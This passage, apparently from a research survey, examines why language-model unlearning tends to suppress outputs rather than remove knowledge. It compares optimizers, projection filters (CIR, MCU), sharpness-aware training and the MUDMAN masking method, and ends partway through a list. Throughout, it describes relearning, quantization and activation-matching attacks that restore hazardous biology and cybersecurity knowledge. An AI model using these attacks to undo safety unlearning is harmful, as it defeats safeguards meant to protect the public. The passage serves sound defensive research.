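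Adding the penalty to the same forget loss changed the outcome, which is good evidence that new suppression is part of why plain gradient difference is fragile. It also means that a model can satisfy a forget loss with less suppression than usual if the objective penalizes suppression.

### Whether suppression comes first in time

Nearly all the evidence about order comes from finished models. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that hidden states can hold any amount of information about a fact while the output reveals none of it. This happens if the fact lies along a direction that shifts all logits equally, since such shifts don't change the softmax output. The theorem supports premise 1 by showing that blocking solutions exist, but it does not show that training reaches them early.

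They also trained a decoder for each layer of unlearned models on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. When asked for the year of a party described in a BBC article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with retrained ones. When trained on five forgotten examples, models from two unlearning methods regained 90% accuracy in fewer epochs than the retrained models. Both results show that knowledge remained after unlearning, but not when the suppression arose.

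No published study appears to probe a language model's internal knowledge at successive steps of unlearning. Xiao and colleagues came closest by saving the model after every unlearning epoch and attacking each copy. But an attack measures how easily answers return, and a model can change a lot within one epoch. Yin and colleagues followed individual steps, but they tracked output margins on models that had already been through unlearning. The claim that suppression comes first is therefore an inference from end states.

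Researchers have directly measured the order in which solutions are learned in other settings. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people learned a rule with exceptions, and the researchers fitted ten strategies to each block of answers. People following the simple rule moved on to the full solution 30.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people using other strategies. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a reasoning model during safety training. Its refusals depended first on the prompt's format and later on sensitive words, and the training signal had almost vanished after about 100 steps. They cite simplicity bias and gradient starvation as an intuition and call their analysis of a simplified model heuristic. Safety training teaches a new behaviour and does not aim to remove knowledge, so it is only an analogy for unlearning.

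The invented examples show that end states are not enough to establish whether blocking came before erosion. In the example with one shared blocking weight, blocking and erosion grow in a fixed proportion throughout training, so blocking accounts for more of the drop in output but does not come earlier. In the two-weight model that starts at $a = 1$, $b = 4$, the stored weight erodes fastest at the beginning, while $a$ is still large. By the time the output has fallen by half, about three quarters of the small amount of erosion has happened.

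## Changing the optimizer

Premise 3, that gradient descent goes to steep or near solutions first, depends on how the optimizer measures a step, so researchers can test the explanation by keeping the forget loss fixed and changing only the update rule. If suppression comes first because of the path training takes, a different rule should at least sometimes lead to a different kind of solution.

### Second-order updates

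Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, made an early case that the choice of optimizer matters for unlearning in language models. They started from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if some examples had been missing from its data. Let $L_f$ be the summed training loss on the forget set, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss on all the data. The estimate is

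$$\theta_{\text{retrained}} \approx \theta_o + H^{-1}\,\nabla L_f(\theta_o)$$

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and fits the numbers 1, 2 and 9 with the loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. Training gives their mean, 4. At that point the gradient of the loss on the 9 is −5 and the total second derivative is 3, so the formula gives $4 - 5/3 \approx 2.33$. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The formula's step is in the right direction but too small, because removing an example also changes the curvature.

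The formula has the same form as a step of Newton's method, which rescales the gradient by the curvature. Jia and colleagues therefore proposed taking many such steps with Sophia, an optimizer that estimates only the diagonal of $H$, and reported better unlearning than with first-order optimizers. However, these steps minimise an ordinary forget loss such as gradient difference. The minimum of that loss is not the retrained model, so the link to retraining is mostly lost. Sophia also caps each weight's step, and weights at the cap move as they would under sign descent.

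Later results for Sophia are mixed. Choi and colleagues used it with NPO on TOFU and raised a 3-billion-parameter model's combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness from 0.61 to 0.71. A retrained model scores 0.74. But when Lang, Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of NPO models to 4 bits in *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), more of the forgotten text came back with Sophia than with any other optimizer they compared. Good scores on the usual tests therefore don't guarantee that the forgetting is stable.

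### Coarser gradients

Lang and colleagues ranked optimizers by how much information about the loss each step uses. Second-order methods use the most, followed by ordinary gradient methods, then methods that compress the gradient, and finally zeroth-order methods, which use only values of the loss. Lang and colleagues found that using less information often made unlearning more robust.

Their compressed optimizers include 8-bit Adam, 1-bit Adam and signSGD. 1-bit Adam keeps only the sign of each entry of Adam's averaged update, and signSGD does the same to the raw gradient. The table gives their results for NPO on the Harry Potter novels. The relearning attack fine-tunes the model for 100 steps on part of the forget set. HellaSwag tests common sense with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%.

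| Optimizer | Reproducing the text, before → after 4-bit rounding | Questions on the novels, before → after relearning | Retain questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.0 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 | 31.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 | 33.2 |
| signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| Adam on a smoothed loss | 0 → 34.5 | 0 → 23.4 | 54.6 | 31.1 |
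| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The attack lowered the original model's score on the questions from 59.4 to 36.8, so 36.8 is a better ceiling for recovery than 59.4. By that standard, the Adam model recovered 95% of the knowledge and the signSGD model 56%.

Lang and colleagues suggest that compression makes a model tolerant of disturbances because it maps slightly different values to the same bits. But compression acts on the updates, while the attacker disturbs the weights, so it isn't clear why compressing one would protect the other. A simpler possible explanation is that sign-based optimizers move the weights further. Suppose the gradient for some weight is pure noise and flips sign at random from batch to batch. With Adam's default averaging, the typical step for that weight is about 0.23 times the learning rate. Taking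 the sign of the average makes every step equal to the full learning rate, which is about four times as large.

The earlier quantization experiments showed that larger changes survive rounding better, but they also do more damage. This is consistent with the fall in the retain score from 53.7 with Adam to 35.9 with 1-bit Adam. But damage can't explain the whole gain, because on the BBC news articles, 1-bit Adam lowered the score for reproducing the text after rounding from 34.0 to 14.4, while the retain score fell only from 43.4 to 42.3.

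Lang and colleagues also tested whether the optimizers had reached different solutions. They mixed the weights of two unlearned models,

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_2$$

and measured forgetting and retention as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. Between Adam and either sign-based optimizer, the scores stayed stable all the way, which suggests that the solutions lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

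The geometry of steepest descent would predict this. Adam without its averages is sign descent, so all three optimizers measure step length with nearly the same norm. Comparing Adam with plain gradient descent or Muon, which use different norms, would test premise 3 much better, but the study included neither.

### Updates without gradients

A zeroth-order optimizer estimates the slope by evaluating the loss at nearby points. It draws $q$ random directions $u_i$, moves the weights a small distance $\mu$ forward and backward along each, and computes

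$$\hat g = \frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(\theta+\mu u_i)-L(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\;u_i$$

On average, this estimate points along the gradient of a smoothed loss $L_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_u[L(\theta+\mu u)]$, which averages the loss around each point. Smoothing flattens narrow valleys more than wide ones. If the forget loss is lower by 1 in a valley 0.1 wide and by 0.8 in a valley 1 wide, averaging over a window of width 1 centred on each valley reduces the narrow valley's depth to 0.1 but leaves the wide valley's at 0.8.

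Each estimate is extremely noisy. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of about 0.00001 with the gradient, so a simple zeroth-order step is almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient. Lang and colleagues used a variant that reduces this noise, but 1,000 steps can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. Zeroth-order training therefore still favors steep directions on average and adds a lot of random movement.

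The smoothed loss does not seem to account for the results by itself. On the novels, Adam on a smoothed loss was much less robust than the zeroth-order optimizer. On the news articles, it barely improved on plain Adam, scoring 29.5 compared with 34.0 after rounding and 46.9 compared with 50.0 after relearning. The comparison with the zeroth-order optimizer isn't decisive, because the two methods may have used different amounts of smoothing.

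Of all the models in the table, the zeroth-order model behaves most like one that never saw the books, although its behaviour alone cannot establish removal. On the test of how much of the novels a model reproduces, it scored 20.7 before rounding and 16.2 after. These scores are closer to the 14.3 and 13.6 of the retrained model in the earlier quantization experiment than Adam's 0 and 48.5 are. The zeroth-order model also kept most of its HellaSwag score. By the usual tests, however, its unlearning was weak, because it still reproduced some of the novels and its retain score fell to 36.6.

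The relearning results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning on the forgotten text made the zeroth-order model worse at answering questions in general. Its score on questions about the novels fell from 23.9 to 16.4, and its retain score fell from 36.6 to 21.1. On the news articles, the two scores fell from 39.2 to 26.3 and from 41.2 to 29.0. The attack therefore can't reveal much about what the model still knows.

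Lang and colleagues found a similar pattern on other benchmarks. On hazardous biology questions, they ran relearning attacks on Zephyr-7B models with 40 forget samples. The zeroth-order models had forgotten less before the attack but recovered less during it, and after enough epochs they did better than every other model. With RMU, however, the zeroth-order model lost much more general ability, averaging 41.5 on three general tests, compared with 53.4 for Adam. On TOFU, zeroth-order NPO again forgot less at first and resisted relearning better than Adam.

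Lang and colleagues conclude that the Adam and zeroth-order solutions lie in separate basins because the scores changed between them in the interpolation test. But the scores had to change along any path, since one endpoint scored 0 and the other 20.7. A barrier, where the loss partway along the path is higher than at both ends, would be better evidence. Even a solution in a separate basin could contain suppressed knowledge.

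### Alternating between the two

The hybrid optimizer combines the precision of Adam with the noise of zeroth-order updates. On the novels, it alternates between 20 Adam steps and 20 zeroth-order steps, starting with Adam and ending with a zeroth-order round. Changing the interval to 5 or 100 steps made little difference. Halving the zeroth-order share of each round made the model less robust, and halving Adam's share made it forget slightly less.

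The hybrid's zeros in the table are lower than a model that had never read the novels would score. Such a model would match some of the text by chance, as the retrained model did, and would probably learn something from 100 steps of training on the books. The hybrid also scored 28.4 on HellaSwag, compared with 50.0 for the original model, and 23.5 on ARC-Challenge, a science test that mostly has four options, compared with 37.3. Apart from the retain questions, little general ability seems to have survived, which may be why relearning had no effect. Adam's NPO model was nearly as damaged, with 31.0 and 27.3, so damage alone probably does not explain the difference between the two models.

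The hybrid's advantage was smaller on the news articles. With gradient difference, rounding raised the hybrid's score for reproducing the text from 9.2 to 19.0, and 1-bit Adam's from 3.6 to 11.8. Relearning raised the hybrid's knowledge score from 25.7 to 40.0.

The training schedules also differed. On the novels, the first-order optimizers ran for one epoch with learning rates of at most $10^{-5}$, while the zeroth-order and hybrid runs lasted up to 1,000 steps with learning rates of up to $5\times10^{-5}$. In earlier experiments, higher learning rates were associated with more robustness to rounding and a higher depth score. Without an Adam run on the longer schedule, we can't tell how much of the hybrid's robustness comes from the zeroth-order steps.

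### Equalising the singular values

Choi and colleagues changed the norm more substantially than Lang and colleagues did. They compared AdamW and Sophia with three optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole: Muon, KLShampoo and SOAP. KLShampoo keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$ and updates the weights along $-L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$. SOAP uses similar averages to rotate the gradient into new axes and then applies Adam along them. If the averages contained only the current gradient $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, KLShampoo and SOAP would both give the spectral step $-UV^\top$, in which every singular value is 1.

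They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and averaged over three runs. The table gives their combined score on TOFU, a harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and usefulness, so a model that does badly on any of the three gets a low score.

| Model, share of authors forgotten, loss | AdamW | Sophia | Muon | KLShampoo | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 5%, gradient difference | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
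| 3B, 5%, NPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 3B, 5%, RMU | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 1B, 10%, gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1B, 10%, NPO | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 1B, 10%, RMU | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

SOAP had the highest or joint highest score in every row, but its lead over the better of AdamW and Sophia was usually 0.03 or less. Muon did no better than Sophia on the larger model. These results support SOAP more than they support equalising singular values in general.

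For the relearning attack, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a random tenth of its forget set and tracked extraction strength. With all three losses, the SOAP model ended with lower extraction strength than the AdamW model. NPO with SOAP stayed close to a retrained model under the same attack, and that retrained model is a better baseline than any in Lang and colleagues' tests. Choi and colleagues report these results as curves, without exact values.

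Extraction strength measures only word-for-word completion, so it can miss facts that a model would express differently. In one example from Choi and colleagues, the models were asked, before any attack, which genre an invented author mainly writes in. The correct answer was health. After unlearning with gradient difference, the AdamW and Muon models still answered correctly, the KLShampoo model answered "Clinical Health Literature", and the SOAP model answered genetics. Choi and colleagues treat genetics as unrelated, but it is close enough to health to raise some doubt.

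### Does equalising reach the minor components?

An optimizer that equalises the gradient's singular values should put more of the update into directions that gradient descent barely uses. The largest gradient directions overlap with the dominant components of the activations, so this should also move more of the change into minor components, which appear to recover more slowly.

If a gradient matrix has 50 singular values of 10 and 1,950 of 1, the top 50 directions account for 72% of its squared length. Making all the singular values equal reduces that share to 2.5%, so the prediction is true of the weight change almost by definition.

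The effect on activations is weaker. If the layer's inputs are also ten times as large along the top 50 directions, these directions account for 99.6% of the squared change in the output under gradient descent, and still account for 72% under the equalised update. The share falls because the output change along each direction is now proportional to the input size rather than to its square.

Muon may also equalise the singular values much less than the ideal step does. In this example, its initial scaling turns the singular values of 10 and 1 into about 0.12 and 0.012. Five rounds of its operation, in the form Choi and colleagues give, then raise them only to 0.75 and 0.09. Their ratio falls from 10 to about 8, and the top 50 directions still hold 63% of the squared length of the update. Common implementations of Muon use a formula that equalises faster, so the real figure depends on which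 version Choi and colleagues ran.

Nobody has tested the prediction directly, and Choi and colleagues did not project their updates or activation changes onto principal components. Their closest experiment replaced the singular values $\Sigma$ of the update with $\Sigma^p$ and lowered $p$ from 1 to 0, which gradually equalises them. Usefulness rose as $p$ fell, both in unlearning and in ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, so the benefit may, as they acknowledge, come from better optimization in general and have little to do with unlearning. They did not measure forgetting or relearning in this experiment.

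They did measure where RMU changed a model. SOAP made larger updates than AdamW in the early blocks and moved the hidden states of forget-set text further, while the hidden states of retain-set text moved about equally far under both optimizers. The loss partly explains why the changes were concentrated in early blocks, because their version of RMU set its target at the seventh block and its forget gradient cannot reach later ones. They suggest that a larger shift may take more fine-tuning to undo. That would explain slower relearning even if no knowledge had disappeared.

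### Discarding the weak components

Bai and colleagues make nearly the opposite change. Their method, spectral saliency unlearning, computes the singular values of each gradient matrix and discards the components with the smallest values, usually the bottom 30%. The argument for discarding these weak components depends on the gradient being the sum $G = G_f + G_r$ of the forget and retain gradients.

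Let $v$ be an input direction with singular value $\sigma = \|Gv\|$. Bai and colleagues prove that if

$$\sigma \le r\left(\|G_f v\| + \|G_r v\|\right), \qquad r < \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$$

then the cosine similarity between $G_f v$ and $G_r v$ is at most $2r^2 - 1$, which is negative. A weak component can therefore be the remainder of two strong gradients that nearly cancel. If the forget gradient contributes 3 and the retain gradient −2.9, the singular value is 0.1. A small step along that direction improves one loss and worsens the other, so leaving it out avoids a bad trade.

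But a component can also be weak because both gradients are small along it. If the forget gradient contributes 0.1 and the retain gradient contributes nothing, the singular value is again 0.1, even though the gradients don't conflict. The method discards this component too, although the component may carry a detail specific to one forgotten fact.

Their results are modest. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, they started from a loss that maximizes the uncertainty of the model's predictions on forget-set text. The average of their forgetting and usefulness scores rose from 0.841 to 0.852 when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, but fell from 0.839 to 0.834 when it had to forget 5%. On CIFAR-10, where the model had to forget a tenth of the images, the average gap to a retrained model across accuracy and privacy measures shrank from 1.21 to 1.10 percentage points. Keeping only the top 10% of components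 widened the gap to 1.86 points, and the model forgot less.

The two spectral methods need not contradict each other. In the example with 2,000 singular values, discarding the bottom 30% removes only about 9% of the squared length, which is a much milder change than equalising them. Both Bai and colleagues and Choi and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention, but only Choi and colleagues tested relearning, which is the result relevant to robustness. Neither study tests the theory that minor components recover slowly, because that theory concerns minor components of forget-set activations, which are different from weak components of a combined gradient.

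### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) keeps the optimizer but evaluates the loss at disturbed weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat the disturbance as a small relearning attack and train the model to keep its forget loss low under the worst one:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ L_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

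For small $\rho$, the worst disturbance points along the gradient, so the inner problem has an approximate solution:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_f}{\|\nabla L_f\|}, \qquad L_f(\theta+\delta^*) \approx L_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L_f(\theta)\|$$

Each training step computes the gradient once to find $\delta^*$, computes it again at $\theta+\delta^*$, and uses the second gradient to update the original weights. The last term penalises steepness, which pushes training towards flatter regions. The method roughly doubled the training time in Lang and colleagues' runs.

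Fan and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B with NPO and compared SAM with other ways of smoothing the loss. The table gives accuracy on biology questions, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scores about 64%.

| Method | Before the attack | 20 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
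| With random disturbances | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| With a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| With a gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| With averaged weights | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

SAM helped most, and it lowered the MMLU score only slightly, to 42% from 44% with plain NPO. But 60 samples were still enough to reverse most of the unlearning, so SAM delayed recovery in this experiment but probably didn't remove the knowledge.

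The disturbance in the formula is also much smaller than the weight change in a real attack. Fan and colleagues set $\rho = 0.01$, and found that 0.001 gave little protection while 0.1 interfered with unlearning. If an attacker uses Adam with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and all 7 billion weights take a full step, the model moves a distance of about 0.84, more than 80 times $\rho$. The min-max problem therefore gives no guarantee against even one such step, and any protection has to come from flatness that extends beyond $\rho$.

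Flatness also does not favour removal over blocking in the two-weight model $f = ab$. Blocking ends at $a=0$, $b=3.87$, and removal at $a=3.87$, $b=0$. The gradient of $f$ has length 3.87 at both points, so they are equally sensitive to a disturbance. SAM gradually shrinks the gap between $a^2$ and $b^2$, which gradient flow keeps constant. But from $a=1$, $b=4$ with $\rho=0.01$, the gap shrinks by only about 0.1% before $a$ reaches zero, so the fact remains almost intact.

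Later comparisons were less favourable to SAM. Xiao and colleagues found that its gains varied between settings and that it often made the model less useful. Lang and colleagues' results agree. On the novels, using SAM with NPO lowered the knowledge score after relearning from 34.8 to 22.5, but also lowered the retain score before relearning from 53.7 to 35.2. With gradient difference on the news articles, the SAM model recovered slightly more than the Adam model, 51.3 compared with 48.2.

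Researchers disagree on whether the forget loss should be flat. *SAUL* (2026) describes Sharp Min–Max, a 2025 method designed to flatten the retain loss but sharpen the forget loss to amplify forgetting.

### Relearning speed as evidence of removal

These experiments show that the update rule can change how quickly forgotten text returns, as expected from premise 3. They are much weaker evidence that any rule removes knowledge before it suppresses output, because slow relearning can also come from deep suppression or damage, as with margin calibration, or from a large weight change.

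Resistance to relearning also depends on the attacker's optimizer. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method to slow relearning by gradient descent. When the researchers used Adam to relearn forgotten images in the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method was about as vulnerable as existing ones. A model may therefore still contain the knowledge and resist one optimizer only because of the shape of the loss along that optimizer's path.

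None of these optimizer comparisons tested whether the knowledge remained in the model. Lang and colleagues relied on outputs and interpolation, and Fan and colleagues on outputs and plots of the loss surface. Choi and colleagues measured how far hidden states moved, which does not show whether another model could still read the answer from them. Lee and colleagues' depth score could test this on the same unlearned models. The zeroth-order models are the most interesting to test, because at least one of them behaved somewhat like a retrained model before any attack. A depth score near 1, in a model that still answers other questions well, would be the first good evidence that changing only the optimizer can remove the knowledge.

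## Changing the permitted directions, the layers or the starting point

A different optimizer changes how fast training follows each route to a low forget loss, but it doesn't rule out any route. Researchers have also tried to remove the conditions that favour blocking the output over removing the knowledge. They have excluded the update directions that forget examples share, frozen the last layers, and moved the model away from its original weights before unlearning. If one of these conditions explains why blocking comes first, changing it should make training remove more of the knowledge.

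### Filtering shared directions out of the update

Unlearning one fact can damage others that resemble it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the updates that would make Llama-3.2-1B forget various facts. Unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, judging by the cosine similarity of the updates. The figure for more distant facts was about 8%.

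Their method, CIR, removes what such updates have in common. For each feed-forward matrix that it trains, it collects the input activations $a_t$ and the output gradients $g_t$ over one pass through the forget set. It then projects the mean and the leading principal components out of both before forming the update:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_t (P_g\, g_t)(P_a\, a_t)^\top$$

Here $P_a$ removes the mean direction and 24 components from the activations, and $P_g$ removes the mean direction and 36 components from the gradients. Any number of components between 12 and 48 worked about as well.

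In the earlier example with shared and private parts, the shared part made up about 99% of an update summed over 10,000 tokens. CIR would discard that shared part and keep the small part that differs between facts, so a step on one token would barely change the outputs for other tokens.

Sondej and Yang paired CIR with MLP Breaking, which pushes feed-forward outputs away from their original values. They also tried losses on the final logits. One that only lowered the correct token's logit stopped the model from producing the answer, but the model could still pick it from multiple-choice options, as one would expect from blocking at the output.

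In the CIR experiments, unlearning hazardous facts from Llama-3.1-8B stopped when the loss on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. No competing method lowered accuracy by more than one point within that limit, so the competitors were allowed a rise of 3%. Even so, after a relearning attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best competitor's on biology and 30 times on cybersecurity. These ratios are less impressive than they sound because the competitor's reduction was close to zero. A fall of 32 points against one of 0.4, for example, would give a ratio of 80. But CIR did raise the loss by only 0.1%, and a whole unlearning run took about five minutes on one GPU.

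In 50 runs with variants of CIR, Sondej and Yang also recorded the accuracy when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then attacked the model. The attack restored accuracy at most to the recorded level, so it partly reversed only the forgetting that came after that point. The durable change therefore came first in these runs, the reverse of the usual order. Because every run used a version of CIR, this is evidence about filtered updates, not about unlearning in general.

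The durable part of the effect may still not be removal of the knowledge. The attack was Deeb and Roger's split test, which can miss suppression that is separate for each fact. CIR deliberately removes the shared part, so a model could pass the test with its knowledge intact. A better test would retrain the model on the hidden facts themselves and compare how quickly it learns them with how quickly a model that had never learned them does.

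Even so, filtering should favour removal to some extent. In the earlier formula for facts that share one blocking weight, each fact in a topic of 100 eroded by 0.1 of the 10 units needed to remove it. If no rule can block more than one fact, each fact erodes by 5 units, as in the isolated case. On this account, CIR changes the mixture of blocking and removal rather than only making the same suppression harder to undo.

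The method also depends on the target being unusual. Sondej and Yang point out that tendencies such as deceptiveness may use representations common in all text, in which case CIR would filter out what it was supposed to unlearn.

### Filtering shared directions out of the loss

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the method that Xiao and colleagues built on their analysis of dominant components, changes the loss and leaves the weight update unfiltered. A projection $P_\perp$ removes the mean direction and the top $K-1$ principal components from each forget-set representation $h$. For RMU, the forget term becomes

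$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\|P_\perp h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2$$

The loss no longer depends on the dominant components, so changing them does not lower it. The version for MLP Breaking applies the same projection to the current and original feed-forward outputs.

The table gives accuracy on held-out questions before and after the relearning attack. The Years dataset contains questions about the dates of twentieth-century events. Accuracy is the average probability of the correct option, and guessing would score 25%.

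| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
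| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MCU alone helps little. Averaged over the six comparisons, it lowers accuracy after the attack by 3 points, and most of that drop comes from RMU on Years. CIR alone lowers accuracy by about 15 points, and adding MCU to CIR lowers it by another 6 points.

This pattern fits poorly with the theory behind MCU, which implies a large gain from moving the loss to minor components. The gain may be small because MCU restricts only the output side of an update. The weight change is still a product of gradients and input activations, and the input activations keep their shared part. Text on the same topic therefore triggers the change, and training on such text can reverse it. CIR filters both the input and output sides. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that MCU's weight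 updates need not stay within the minor components.

Combining MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU reduced general ability only slightly. The MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 64.7, 64.5 and 63.8 on the three datasets, while RMU alone lowered it to between 45.5 and 56.8.

To test whether the dominant directions matter, Xiao and colleagues replaced them with other sets of the same size, 32 directions for cybersecurity and 8 for biology. All runs used MLP Breaking with CIR.

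| Directions removed from the loss | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| Mean and top components | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Middle components | 19.6 → 36.9 | 22.5 → 29.3 |
| Random directions | 19.9 → 37.6 | 21.6 → 29.7 |

Removing middle or random directions had almost no effect, so the number of directions removed doesn't explain the gain. But 32 random directions out of 4,096 hold less than 1% of the variance on average, while the top components hold most of it, so removing random ones barely changes the loss. A control that removed enough random directions to match the variance of the top components would show whether the choice of directions matters or only how much variance is removed.

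In the first column, three of the models scored about 20% on cybersecurity before the attack, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model that consistently avoids the right answer must still have some information about it. Removing the top components brought the score back to about chance, as would be expected if this removed that information. However, a five-point gap is weak evidence with only about 41 held-out questions.

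Different starting scores also make it harder to compare models after the attack, so Xiao and colleagues picked pairs that had forgotten equally well. On cybersecurity, the pair started at about 24%, and the attack raised the score to 38.9% for the model with CIR alone and 32.6% for the model with both CIR and MCU. On biology, the pair scored 29.6% and 25.4% after the attack, respectively. On two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, adding MCU to CIR lowered the scores on hazardous questions after the attack by 5 to 9 points.

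Removing the mean seems to matter more than expected from the theorems, which concern variation around it. On biology, removing principal components but not the mean gave 35.4% after the attack, worse than CIR alone. On cybersecurity, removing only the mean and one component gave 32.4%, almost as good as removing 32 directions. This fits the earlier calculation in which a small shared mean came to dominate the update. However, the results are noisy. On biology, removing the mean and one component gave 36.7%, while a four-direction setting gave 24.3%.

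Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the model at perturbed weights, worked better than MCU as an addition to CIR on cybersecurity (28.5% after the attack), but worse on biology and Years.

Xiao and colleagues also tried the attack that trains the model's activations to match the original's. It raised the cybersecurity score from 19.1% to 35.8% with CIR alone, and from 25.8% to 28.7% with CIR and MCU together. This attack is stronger, but it has the same weakness as the split test.

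### Masking harmful updates and simulating the attacker

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) filters the update weight by weight. Its disruption masking lets a weight change only if the step that improves the forget loss would also improve the retain loss. If the unlearning gradient is (2, −1, 3) and the retain gradient is (0.5, 0.2, −1), only the first weight changes. The retain gradient is a running average over recent batches, so a single unusual batch does not determine which weights may change.

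The mask excludes blocking that harms retained text, but not blocking that only forget-set text triggers, because such a change has almost no retain gradient and about half of its weights will have matching signs by chance. The mask is also less precise than filtering whole directions. In Sondej and Yang's example with the two capitals, the unwanted effect on Madrid was 33% as large as the wanted effect on a reworded question about Paris when the mask applied to individual weights, and 5% as large when it applied to whole rows and columns.

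MUDMAN's other main component, meta-learning, addresses what happens after the model has blocked the answer. At regular intervals, the method copies the model and trains the copy, called the adversary, to produce the forget-set text again. It then computes the unlearning gradient on the adversary and applies it to the main model. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning makes the harmful parts of a network dormant, so that backpropagation can no longer identify them, and that training the adversary reactivates them.

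The two-weight model $f = ab$ illustrates this hypothesis. Once blocking has reduced the output weight $a$ to zero, with $b = 3.87$, the gradient for the stored fact $b$ is also zero. An adversary that relearns the fact returns to $a = 1$, $b = 4$, where the gradient for $b$ is 1, which restores some pressure towards removal. But the gradient for $a$ is 4 at the same point, so the adversary's gradient still pushes four times as hard towards blocking as towards removal. Meta-learning weakens premise 4, that little pressure towards removal remains, but does not give removal an advantage.

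The researchers tested these components on three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, using Python code and molecular biology as forget sets. They ran an automated search of hundreds of trials to find the best settings for each version, and ended every trial with the same relearning attack. MUDMAN did 40% better than their adaptation of TAR, an earlier meta-learning method, and disruption masking accounted for most of this difference. Meta-learning and scaling the unlearning gradient to a constant length also clearly helped on hazardous biology questions, but in the other tests, leaving out either one sometimes made no difference. Scaling helped a lot in one test on the smallest model, where the forget loss after relearning was 8.5 with it and 4.8 without it.

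General performance fell only slightly, because the search rejected any run in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05 or, on the biology task, the MMLU score fell by more than one point.

MUDMAN worked best when training changed only the matrix that decides how strongly each neuron activates. The likely reason, according to Sondej and colleagues, is that backpropagation cannot update an inactive neuron's incoming or outgoing weights, so relearning cannot bring the neuron back. This would make suppression hard to undo, but the neuron's output vector would still contain whatever it did before. They acknowledge that only a test like Deeb and Roger's could show whether the method removes capabilities.

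They also report on methods that failed, including some designed to force erasure directly, for example by allowing only updates that shrink weights or activations. These did no better than plain backpropagation, although the researchers tested most of them in isolation on a 14-million-parameter model. Penalising the growth of neurons that suppress the answer has had better results in larger models.

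### Re-inserting blocks into the original model

Another group of methods tries to stop the end of the network from hiding what earlier layers contain. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, call layers that hide knowledge "cover layers". Their method, KUnBR, works as follows:

1. Unlearn the whole model briefly with gradient difference.
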